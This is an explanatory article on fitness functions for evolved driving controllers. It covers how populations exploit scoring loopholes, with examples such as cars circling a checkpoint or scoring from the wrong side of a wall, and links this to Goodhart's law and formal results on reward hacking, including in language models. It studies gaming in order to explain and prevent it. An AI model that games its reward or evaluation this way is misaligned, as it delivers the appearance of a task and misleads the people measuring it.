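# Fitness functions for evolved driving agents, and how evolving populations exploit them

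## How a driving controller is evolved

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods that imitate natural selection. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat this many times. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used them to produce control programs for small robots and simulated vehicles, in a field known as evolutionary robotics.

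A driving controller is a program that turns sensor readings, such as the distance to a wall, into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. It is often a small neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. The designer writes a fitness function rather than the driving rules. This function scores each controller after a timed run, called a trial, and the algorithm uses the scores to choose which controllers to copy. Designers also influence the outcome through their choice of sensors and track, but they state what they want in the fitness function.

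### The car and its network

*Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing* (Togelius and Lucas, 2005) describes an experiment small enough to follow from start to finish. Togelius and Lucas based their simulation on a tabletop arena at the University of Essex, where they worked, that was used for racing radio-controlled toy cars about 17 centimetres long. The simulated track measures 400 by 300 pixels. The car skids if it corners too fast. It bounces off walls, and a collision can leave it facing the wrong way. They kept the physics simple because evolution needs thousands of trials and each one takes computing time.

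The toy's transmitter has only on/off switches, so the car accepts nine commands: forward, backward or no power, each combined with left, right or straight ahead. Togelius and Lucas tried several kinds of controller, and only one kind learned to race well. It was a neural network that received the world from the driver's point of view, through six inputs:

- a constant value of 1;
- the car's speed;
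- three wall sensors, each looking along a straight line for up to 100 pixels and giving a higher reading the nearer the wall;
- a sensor for the angle between the car's heading and the next checkpoint, a point on the track that serves to measure progress.

Each unit in the network's intermediate layer multiplies every input by a connection weight, adds up the results, and maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1 with the hyperbolic tangent function. The network then computes two outputs from these values in the same way. If the first output is above 0.3, the car drives forward; if it is below −0.3, the car reverses; otherwise the motor is off. The second output controls the steering in the same way.

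Because the wiring never changes, a list of weights describes the whole network. Another network in the same study, with seven inputs, seven intermediate units and two outputs, had 7 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 63 weights. For the six-input controller, the angle and range of each wall sensor evolved along with the weights, so cars in the same population could sense the track differently.

### One generation

A trial lasts 500 time steps, which is 25 seconds of driving at the simulator rate of 20 steps per second given in Togelius's doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation* (2007). Five checkpoints, which the 2005 paper calls aim points, lie around the track. The score is the number of checkpoints the car reaches in the correct order, plus a fraction for its progress towards the next one, so a lap is worth 5. Ten conference visitors each drove the simulated car by keyboard several times.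 Their best scores averaged 11.86, a little over two laps, and the highest was 15.97, compared with 16.04 for the best evolved controller.

The population holds 100 controllers. In each generation the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. It runs every controller on the track and records the scores.
2. It sorts the population by score.
3. It deletes the worse half and fills the gap with copies of the better half.
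4. It mutates every controller except the two best, by adding a small random number to each weight. The random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Then the next generation begins. A run of 100 generations required 10,000 evaluations and took 4 minutes and 22 seconds on a laptop of the time.

Truncation selection deletes the lowest-ranked controllers and refills the population from the highest-ranked ones. Elitism spares the best few from mutation, so the top score cannot fall from one generation to the next unless luck affects the scores. A random mutation is as likely to turn the wheel the wrong way as the right way, and the population improves only because selection keeps the better variants.

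Under truncation selection only the order of the scores counts. The controller in 50th place gets a copy and the one in 51st disappears, however small the gap between them. Other algorithms use the size of the score as well. One common rule makes the chance that controller *i* becomes a parent equal to its share of the population's total score:

P(*i*) = score(*i*) / (sum of all scores)

Under fitness-proportionate selection, a controller that scores twice the population mean has two offspring on average, so a single very large score has more influence than it would under truncation selection.

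Studies also differ in their algorithms and simulators. The standard algorithm in Togelius's thesis leaves the better half of the population unchanged and mutates only its copies, while genetic algorithms usually combine two parents in each offspring. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's wiring together with its weights. TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) is an open-source simulator with detailed physics, including tyre grip and fuel consumption. The *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013) used it for a competition in which controllers had to race on tracks unknown to their designers. Both NEAT and TORCS remain in use. *Autonomous Car Driving using Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm* (Milvydas, 2025), a master's thesis at Vilnius University,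 compares NEAT with two other learning methods in TORCS.

### The score as a stand-in

The algorithm compares numbers throughout this loop, and no one watches the driving. In the Essex experiment, the number measures progress past checkpoints. Progress is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the driving skill the designer wants. Some proxy is unavoidable because skill has no direct measure. Togelius and Lucas list the lack of an objective measure of driving quality as a problem for their study.

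Gaming means raising the score through behaviour that the designer did not intend and would reject on seeing it. The Essex pair found that one controller "exploited a glitch in the fitness function" and collected credit for progress without getting round the track. Their best cars also hit walls, seemingly on purpose, wherever the rebound helped them round a corner. Nobody had asked for this, but it was not gaming, because a toy car survives any crash and the pair reported the behaviour as part of excellent driving. The same manoeuvre would be gaming in a simulation meant to train a full-sized car. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends on what the designer wanted the vehicle for, which the fitness function may not reflect at all.

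### Fitness and reward

Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training a controller by trial and error, also works from a number that stands in for the task. The number there is a reward, and in most versions the learner can receive one at every time step. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, treat evolution as one of two routes to solving the same class of problems. They compare it with temporal-difference learning, which keeps a running prediction V of the reward still to come from each situation and corrects the prediction after every step:

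V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α [*r* + V(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

Here *s* is the present situation, *s′* the next one, *r* the reward just received and α a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a car hits a wall at step 300 and receives a penalty, the update lowers the prediction for the situation just before the crash. Over repeated runs, the lower prediction spreads to the earlier situations that led to the crash, and the learner comes to avoid them.

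When a car crashes, it makes less progress and its score after 500 steps is lower, but evolution has no record of which step was the cause. Moriarty and colleagues describe credit assignment as implicit: controllers that make poor decisions leave fewer offspring, so those decisions become rarer over the generations. But a controller can keep making poor decisions for a long time if its total score is good enough.

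A designer can turn any reward scheme into a fitness function by adding up the rewards from a trial. Turning a fitness function into a reward scheme is harder, as Togelius points out, because someone has to decide which steps deserve the credit, and for many problems some reward schemes work well and others fail completely. He compared evolution with temporal-difference learning on a task in which a car drives between waypoints. In the blog post *evolution versus td learning revisited*, Togelius (2007) reports that temporal-difference learning occasionally produced decent driving within a few hundred time steps, far faster than expected. But the same settings worked in one run and failed in the next, cars often unlearned what they had learned, and the best evolved controllers were consistently better. He could not say how much of this difference came from the experimenters' greater experience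 with evolution. Reinforcement learning has also changed a great deal since 2007, so the ranking should carry little weight today.

Reinforcement learning, like evolution, can use one number per trial instead of one per step. Large language models trained with reinforcement learning often get a single reward for a whole response. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained such models with an evolutionary method, also using one reward per response. They found less reward hacking, the usual term for gaming in reinforcement learning, than with the standard methods.

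Qiu and colleagues' algorithm makes about 30 randomly altered versions of one model, scores them, and shifts the model by an average of the alterations weighted by score. They attribute its resistance to gaming to the way it improves a whole group of neighbouring solutions, which is harder to do with a trick than improving a single one. The Essex algorithm copies individual winners and keeps the top two unchanged, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights can survive there. Qiu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that evolution in general is immune to gaming.

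### How much of the solution to write in

Anyone who designs a fitness function has to decide how far to prescribe the method as well as the goal. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the functions that researchers had used, mostly in work with real robots, and sorts them by how much prior knowledge of the solution each kind contains.

| Class | What raises the score | Prior knowledge |
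|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing recorded actions, such as a human driver's | Very high |
| Behavioural | Moving or reacting in a certain way | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, harder ones later in the run | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of behaviour and achievement | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in harder and harder surroundings | Moderate |
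| Competitive | Doing well against other controllers in the same environment | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Achieving the task, by whatever means | Very low |

A behavioural term scores how the vehicle moves. To get a robot that avoids obstacles, a designer might reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues observe that such a robot is, strictly speaking, evolving to turn when its front sensors respond, not to avoid obstacles. Selection favours turning even if the designer is wrong to believe that it will keep the robot clear of obstacles.

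An aggregate term scores only what the vehicle has achieved, such as whether it finished the race, and not how it drove. The population may therefore evolve driving that its designer would never have thought of. But if the task is hard, no controller in the random first population can do any of it, so all of them score the same and selection has no basis for choosing among them. In this situation, called the bootstrap problem, "there is no fitness gradient", as *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) puts it, and the population drifts into uninteresting regions of the search space.

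The problem is more serious for some tasks than others. A wheeled vehicle moves as soon as its motor is on, so a score for distance usually separates the controllers early, whereas a score for winning races may not separate them for a very long time. The Essex experiment had a mild version of the problem. All weights start at zero, and a network of zeros outputs zero, so every car stands still in the first generation. No car moves until mutation has pushed some network's output past 0.3. After that, a car that creeps a few pixels towards the first checkpoint outranks the ones that have not moved, because the score gives credit for partial progress. If the score had counted only completed laps, the creeping car would have ranked no higher than the others.

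Partial credit of this kind is typical of tailored functions, which combine scores for achievement with scores for behaviour or for getting part of the way. It also builds an assumption into the function. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a lamp and earns more the closer it comes. This assumes that closer is better, which may be false in a building full of walls and corridors. The Essex function relies on a similar assumption about checkpoints, and the glitch lay in that assumption.

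Incremental functions deal with the bootstrap problem by making the task easy first. In one simulated experiment in the survey, a robot had to pick up a peg and drop it outside an arena, and its score was the time left when it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot began each trial holding the peg. For the next 400, it began with the peg in front of its gripper, and only in the last 100 did it start from a random position. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, but the designer had to know a sensible order for learning the task. Another experiment, a team game in a maze, switched functions automatically. Until a controller won a game, the robots earned points for distance and lost points for getting stuck. After the first win, only game results counted.

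The survey does not establish which class works best. It found few direct comparisons, none with results that would generalise, and Nelson and colleagues note that most failed attempts will never have been published. Their ranking also reflects the aim of having robots discover things their designers did not know. Prior knowledge is less of a drawback for someone who mainly wants a car to stay on the road, provided it is correct and the population cannot satisfy it in some unwanted way. Most researchers had chosen functions from the middle and upper part of the table. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the largest group, and their designers had arrived at them by trial and error.

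## Why selection favours the score over the skill

The algorithm uses a fitness function, whatever its class, only to select which controllers to copy. Skill rises or falls as a by-product, and an equation from evolutionary biology gives the size of the change.

### Copies and skill

George Price derived the equation around 1970, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out the derivation. Give every controller two numbers: its skill *z*, and the number of copies *w* that it has in the next generation. Selection then changes the mean skill of the population by

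Δ(mean skill) = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (mean of *w*)

The covariance is positive when controllers with more copies than average also tend to have more skill than average, and negative when they tend to have less. Biologists call *w* fitness, which can mislead here because *w* counts descendants, not the score a fitness function assigns.

Under the halving-and-copying algorithm, *w* is 2 for every controller in the higher-scoring half and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1. The equation then reduces to the mean skill of the survivors minus the mean skill of the whole population. The score affects this difference only by determining which controllers survive. A proxy therefore improves driving only while the higher-scoring half drives better, on average, than the current population as a whole. How closely score and skill were correlated ten generations ago, or are correlated among human drivers, makes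 no difference.

The full equation has a second term for everything that changes between parent and copy:

Δ(mean skill) = Cov(*w*, *z*) / (mean of *w*) + E(*w* Δ*z*) / (mean of *w*)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in skill between a controller and its copies, and E is the average over the population. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the equation to evolutionary algorithms and shows that selection contributes only to the first term, while mutation and recombination contribute only to the second. A random change to a working controller usually does more harm than good, so the second term is usually negative. If the survivors are no better than average, driving will usually get worse, because nothing offsets the damage from mutation.

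Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, true of any population by definition, which some biologists dismiss as a tautology. He says that it cannot be used to track a population over many generations without further assumptions. An invented example can supply those assumptions.

### Eight invented cars

In the table, skill is a mark out of 10 from a judge who watches the driving. The algorithm has access only to the score, and it keeps the four highest-scoring cars.

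| Car | Skill | Score before the loophole | Copies | Score after the loophole | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Before the loophole appears, the score is an excellent proxy for skill. The two have a correlation of 0.93, and selecting on the score raises mean skill from 4.5 to 6.5 in one generation.

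Now suppose that a mutation lets car A, the worst driver, collect 40 points without driving any better. The correlation drops to −0.45. Mean skill still rises in the first generation, to 5.25, because A takes only one of the four places and three good drivers take the others. The trouble shows later:

| Generation | Cars with the loophole | Mean score | Mean skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
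| 1 | 2 of 8 | 15.3 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 40 | 1 |

The mean score rises in every generation, so a designer who plots only the score sees a successful run. A designer who checks the driving after a single generation also sees an improvement.

Fitness-proportionate selection would lower mean skill sooner. Car A has 40 of the population's 75 points, so on average it would receive 4.3 of the 8 copies, and mean skill would fall to 3.2 in the first generation.

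### Seven generations to take over

The Essex population had 100 cars. If one car exploits a loophole that earns the top score, then, ignoring mutation, there are 2 such cars after one generation, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Those 64 fill the better half of the population, so after the seventh generation every car exploits the loophole. Seven generations took about 18 seconds on the Essex laptop.

Günter Rudolph defines the takeover time of a selection method as the expected number of rounds of selection until copies of the best individual fill a population that began with only one. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, where they worked out growth rates for several common methods, though not for truncation selection. If truncation selection keeps the best half of the population and makes two copies of each survivor,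 the takeover time is the base-2 logarithm of the population size, rounded up. Takeover therefore takes only three generations longer in a population of 1,000 than in one of 100. If the algorithm keeps only the best tenth and makes ten copies of each survivor, takeover in a population of 100 cars takes two generations.

Truncation selection uses only the order of the scores, so a loophole that scores one point more than driving as intended spreads as fast as one that scores a thousand points more. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the speed depends on the size of the advantage. If cars with the loophole score *s* times as much as the others, the ratio of cars with it to cars without it grows on average by a factor of *s* per generation. The loophole then spreads from 1 car in 100 to 99 in 100 in about 4 generations if *s* is 10, and in about 96 if *s* is 1.1.

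Mutation slows the spread of the trick because some copies lose it. If each survivor leaves two copies, the trick still spreads as long as more than half of them keep it. Elitism copies the best cars unchanged, so it can preserve a trick that most mutated copies lose. After a takeover, every car descends from the one that found the loophole, and the good drivers of generation 0 have no descendants. A designer who then repairs the fitness function has to restart from a population of bad drivers.

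### Goodhart's law

The eight cars are an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. People more often quote a later version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that go by this name and mention evolutionary selection as one of the pressures that can trigger them.

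Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is inexact. If a score is skill plus random error, the top-scoring car is probably a good driver with an error in its favour, so it is less skilled than its score suggests. When skill and error follow bell curves of equal width, only half of a car's lead over the average score is skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but it only slows progress, because higher scorers are still better drivers on average.

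In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the population towards scores at which the old relationship between score and skill no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that worked for ordinary cars but leaves out something that grows with the score. Or the relationship may change abruptly beyond some point, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. The loophole is also a change in regime. Between 2 and 8 points, cars with higher scores drive better, but the only car at 40 points is car A.

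Causal Goodhart occurs when score and skill are correlated, but raising the score does not improve the skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with chatbot answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but selecting answers for length yields long answers that are no better. Likewise, a car that reads corners well may brake often and also get far, but rewarding braking selects for cars that brake often, whether or not they read corners well.

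The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires somebody with aims of their own, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. An evolved driving network has no aims and no information about its fitness function. But as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate a population on a scorer's mistakes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from the literature on AI systems that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

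### Is there a proxy that nothing can game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this question for reinforcement learning. Their term for a controller is a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *J*₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) is the total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

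*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In words, the proxy prefers π and the true reward prefers π′. One such pair is enough, and ties do not count.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, because any choice of rooms that earns more than another under the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

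Under the paper's main theorem, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same total reward, or if both rank all policies in the same order. In the second case, the proxy is as good as the true reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.

A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Suppose the designer values the fraction of time a car spends at racing speed, *f*, minus twice the fraction it spends scraping a wall, *h*, while the proxy rewards only *f*. A stochastic policy's action probabilities can be changed by tiny amounts, so near almost any policy there is another with *f* and *h* both higher by 0.01. Its proxy score is 0.01 higher, but its value to the designer is 0.01 lower. Unless one set of weights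 is a positive multiple of the other, some small change to the policy will raise one total and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. It applies to any set in which every policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, and the set of all nearly optimal policies meets this condition.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so it may not contain the nearby policy that would make the proxy hackable. Suppose three controllers have *f* and *h* of 0.2 and 0, 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.8 and 0.1. The designer values them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks them in the same order, so it is unhackable on this set. A second theorem states that for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually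 changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line.

The main theorem doesn't rule out a safe proxy for a finite set, such as a population of 100 evolved controllers, but the designer's proxy may still be unsafe, and mutation changes the set in every generation. If mutation adds a fourth controller to the three above, with a score *f* of 0.9 and a value to the designer *h* of 0.3, it has the highest score of the four but half the value of the previous best. To be safe for a whole run, a proxy has to rank every controller that mutation might produce. The Essex car chooses among nine commands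 at each of 500 steps, which allows up to 9⁵⁰⁰ command sequences, a number with 478 digits.

The theorems do not formally cover most driving simulators. They assume a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, whereas a simulated car's position and speed vary continuously. The 2026 paper also leaves the continuous case open. Nothing in the geometrical argument suggests that the problem is milder in continuous environments.

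The definition is also stricter than evolution requires. Among 100 cars there are 4,950 pairs, but if truncation selection keeps the top half, only the 2,500 pairs with one car on each side of the cut affect which cars are copied. A proxy can misjudge several hundred of those pairs and still raise mean skill, because the Price equation depends on averages across the population. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also criticises the definition as too strict, because a proxy must match the true reward up to scaling to count as unhackable. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect any proxy to be immune to gaming, but it can't be used to predict how soon a particular one will fail.

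### How hard to select

How soon a proxy fails depends partly on the strength of selection and partly on the kind of error in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, is critical. Their proof assumed that the error was independent of the goal, an assumption Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*.

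Both papers model the score as skill plus error, look only at candidates above some threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If skill and error both follow bell curves, and skill varies more than error, the expected skill of the selected candidates keeps growing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the score becomes a weaker guide to differences within the selected group. If huge errors are rare but still common enough that an extreme score almost always comes from one, harder selection brings no further gain, which is the weak form of the law. In the strong form, large errors go together with low skill, and expected skill falls to its minimum. Loopholes often produce errors of this kind, since a car that circles one checkpoint for credit is not getting round the track.

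*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turning point lies when a language model produces *n* answers and the highest-scoring one wins. Let right answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones are more spread out, a larger *n* helps until roughly

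*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

and hurts after that. With a difference of 2 between the means and 0.5 between the standard deviations, *n*\* is about 3,000. With a difference of 1 between the standard deviations, it is about 7. Replace right and wrong answers with honest and gaming cars, and a designer who has never seen the gaming cars has no means of estimating their spread. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, for general-purpose AI, that because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers should limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

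*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which the *K* best of *N* individuals reproduce, ranked by inherited quality plus random noise. Allowing fewer parents sped up progress only to a threshold, beyond which it slowed progress because luck increasingly decided which individuals reproduced. The paper measures selection by log *K* / log *N*, which runs from 0 for a single parent to 1 for no selection. Keeping 50 cars out of 100 gives 0.85, which is fairly weak selection.

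A car's offspring can inherit a trick that exploits a loophole, but not a lucky score caused by noise. Weaker selection therefore cures the slowdown that Talyigás and colleagues found under noise, but it only delays a trick from taking over the population, unless mutation destroys the trick faster than selection can copy it.

The amount of information behind the proxy matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this on language models. A model with 70 billion parameters acted as the true judge, and smaller models learned to imitate it from up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the smaller models, the gain in true quality was roughly proportional to

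√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting behaviour. Past the point where *K* reaches log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. Because of the logarithm, squaring the amount of data only doubles the distance that is safe. Nobody trains a hand-written fitness function on comparisons, so the formula does not transfer to it. The underlying point probably does: a longer run with a larger population is worth having only if the measure contains enough information to guide it.

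A rise followed by a fall is not inevitable. Wahi's simplest counterexample is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks everything correctly, so no amount of selection on it does harm. At the other extreme, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the goal, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes disaster, while a sufficiently limited one can still do better than no optimisation.

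### A wrong measure or a weak search

A weak search can thus make a bad fitness measure look good. When a population still drives badly after many generations, the measure may be wrong, so that bad driving earns the highest scores, or the search may be too weak to find the good driving that would score higher. The two faults can look the same on the track. More generations, a larger population or better sensors may fix a weak search, but if the measure is wrong, they give the algorithm more chances to find a loophole.

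One test is to use the same fitness function to score a driver known to be good, such as a person or a hand-written program. The search is at fault if the good driver outscores the evolved cars, and the fitness function is at fault if a car that drives badly outscores the good driver. Togelius and Lucas could compare their evolved cars with the conference visitors who drove by keyboard, and the best person and the best evolved car scored almost the same. The comparison is fair only if the person or program has roughly the same information and controls as the evolved car.

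Passing the test once is not conclusive, because a stronger search may find behaviour that a weaker one missed. Skalse and colleagues cite a case from reinforcement learning in which better optimisation taught a simulated running animal to cartwheel. It scored so far above all previous results that it broke the simulator. Wahi distinguishes what a method can represent from what its search finds. The Essex network could represent many ways of scoring points while driving badly, but only those that mutation happens to reach appear in a run.

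The two faults can also occur together. Suppose good driving earns 50 points and a loophole earns 40, but the loophole needs only one small mutation while good driving needs many. The fitness function ranks the two correctly, and a good driver would pass the test above. Cars with the loophole still take over the population within seven generations of its discovery, while the best cars without it are earning 8 points. From then on, a car without the loophole must earn more than 40 points to outrank them, and selection removes the intermediate drivers from which such a car could evolve.

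## Rewarding distance and checkpoints

The simplest fitness function for a driving controller rewards distance. There are several ways to measure distance, and each has its own loophole.

### Four measures on one track

Path length is the total distance a car drives, summed over time steps. In a trial of fixed duration, rewarding path length is the same as rewarding average speed. The direction of travel does not affect the score, so a car can score well by driving in tight circles or back and forth.

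Straight-line distance from the start depends only on a car's first and last positions, so driving in circles earns almost nothing. But a racetrack is a loop, so a car that parks at the far end outscores one that completes the lap.

A checkpoint score counts the checkpoints that the car reaches in a fixed order. A car that circles at one checkpoint gets credit for it only once. With five checkpoints, a car that drives the wrong way round earns little more than one point per lap instead of five. Cars may still exploit the score if "reaching" a checkpoint only means coming within a certain distance of it, because a car may be able to do that from the wrong side of a wall.

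Centre-line progress is measured by finding the point on the middle of the road nearest to the car and recording how far along the track it lies, plus the length of each completed lap. Driving in circles on the road gains nothing, but the measure becomes unreliable when a car leaves the road. On a circular track, a car in the infield could drive small circles around the track's centre and earn a full lap for each one. Where two stretches of road run side by side, the nearest point can also jump from one to the other.

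An invented track allows a comparison. It has two straights and two semicircular bends, each 100 metres long, so a lap is 400 metres. The road is 20 metres wide, the start is halfway along a straight, and the five checkpoints are 80 metres apart. Each trial lasts 60 seconds. Three cars take part:

- The circling car holds its steering to one side and drives circles of 4.5 metres radius at 6 metres per second, about as fast as tyres with ordinary grip allow.
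- The beginner tries to follow the road at 10 metres per second. It gets round the first bend and hits the wall at the second, after 250 metres.
- The skilled car averages 14 metres per second for the whole minute.

| Measure | Circling car | Beginner | Skilled car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 360 m | 250 m | 840 m |
| Straight-line distance from the start | 7 m | 81 m | 40 m |
| Checkpoints in order | 0 | 3 | 10 |
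| Centre-line progress | −4 m | 250 m | 840 m |

The circling car beats the beginner by 110 metres on path length but loses by 254 metres on centre-line progress, because it finishes slightly behind the start line. The skilled car beats the circling car on both measures, but an early population has no skilled cars. Constant steering is about the simplest behaviour a network can produce, so the circling car is likely to appear first and, if fitness is path length, take over the population.

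Scoring by straight-line distance from the start ranks the beginner above the skilled car, which has driven 2.1 laps and is back within 40 metres of the start. A car gets the highest possible score, 91 metres, by parking in either bend at the point farthest from the start. A car that stops after exactly one lap scores 0.

The order in which cars must pass the checkpoints matters as much as the number of checkpoints. Suppose every pass earned a point, regardless of order, and one checkpoint lay on the circling car's path. The circling car completes 12 full circles in a minute, so it would earn at least 12 points, while the skilled car would earn 10.

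### The Essex checkpoints

The best driver that Togelius and Lucas evolved scored 16.04 points. At five points a lap, that is 3.2 laps, or one checkpoint every 1.6 seconds. It beat the best conference visitor, Jay Bradley of the University of Edinburgh, by only 0.07 points, or about a tenth of a second. The score also included a very small random term, which Togelius and Lucas had added to encourage neutral mutations, so the two drivers were effectively level.

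The averages are further apart. The best controllers from ten evolutionary runs averaged 13.59 points, compared with 11.86 for the visitors' best attempts, a difference of about a third of a lap. But each evolutionary run had 10,000 trials on this one track, always from the same starting position, while the visitors had a few tries at a keyboard.

A car could score well without detecting the checkpoints. When Togelius and Lucas disabled the checkpoint sensor, the evolved cars more or less followed the outer wall at high speed, and the best of them averaged 10.97.

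Another type of controller exploited a flaw in the fitness function. It had no wall sensors and instead received the car's position, velocity, speed and orientation. Togelius and Lucas call this third-person information, since a camera above the track might supply it. These controllers had to deal with the walls through coordinates alone, and most did badly. The best from each run averaged 2.94 points, a little over half a lap, but at least one run produced a controller that scored more than 6.

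None of the third-person cars drove properly round the track, even though six points should mean a lap and a fifth. The top scorer went into the box in the centre of the track, where it could get close enough to the checkpoints on the left side to raise its score without going round the box's left wall. Evidently a car could get credit for being near a checkpoint even with a wall in between. Requiring cars to collect the checkpoints in order did not prevent this, since a score above 6 means that the car had collected all five in the correct order and then the first one again. Togelius and Lucas report that third-person controllers exploited weak spots in the fitness function several times, and write that "these must be rectified".

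The cars with wall sensors evolved under the same fitness function, with the same loophole. For them, driving round the track was worth up to 16 points and the box only about 6, so the trick could not have competed with good driving for long. The human visitors averaged nearly twice as much as the car in the box, so the function did rank good driving above the trick. Evolution also could not produce good driving in the third-person cars. A better definition of "reaches" would have removed the false score of 6, but Togelius and Lucas would still have had cars that managed about half a lap.

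### Distance or lap time

In *GP-RARS*, Shichel and Sipper tried two fitness measures in the Robot Auto Racing Simulator (RARS), on which TORCS is based. One was the distance a driver covered in a fixed time, and the other was the time it took to cover a fixed distance, which is what decides a race. They used genetic programming to evolve formulas instead of neural networks. Each driver had two formulas, one for the desired speed and one for the steering angle, built from quantities such as the distance the car could go straight ahead before leaving the road. They evolved a population of 250 drivers for up to 255 generations on the Sepang circuit.

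The first measure, Race Distance, is the number of feet a car covers in 250 seconds of simulated time. The second, Modified Race Time, doesn't produce a number. It is a rule for deciding which of two drivers is fitter:

1. If both complete the lap, the one with the shorter time is fitter.
2. If only one completes the lap, that one is fitter.
3. If neither does, the one that travelled farther is fitter.

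This works only with selection methods that compare drivers directly. Shichel and Sipper drew three drivers at random and made the fittest of them a parent.

Lap time alone would have caused a bootstrap problem, because in early generations cars crashed or crawled and none finished. The third part of the rule ranks those cars by distance. Shichel and Sipper define distance as what the car "traverses", which could include driving in circles. A car that circled fast enough could outrank one that went round the track under Race Distance, but under Modified Race Time the second part of the rule would place it below any car that had finished a lap, regardless of distance. Shichel and Sipper report no circling under either measure.

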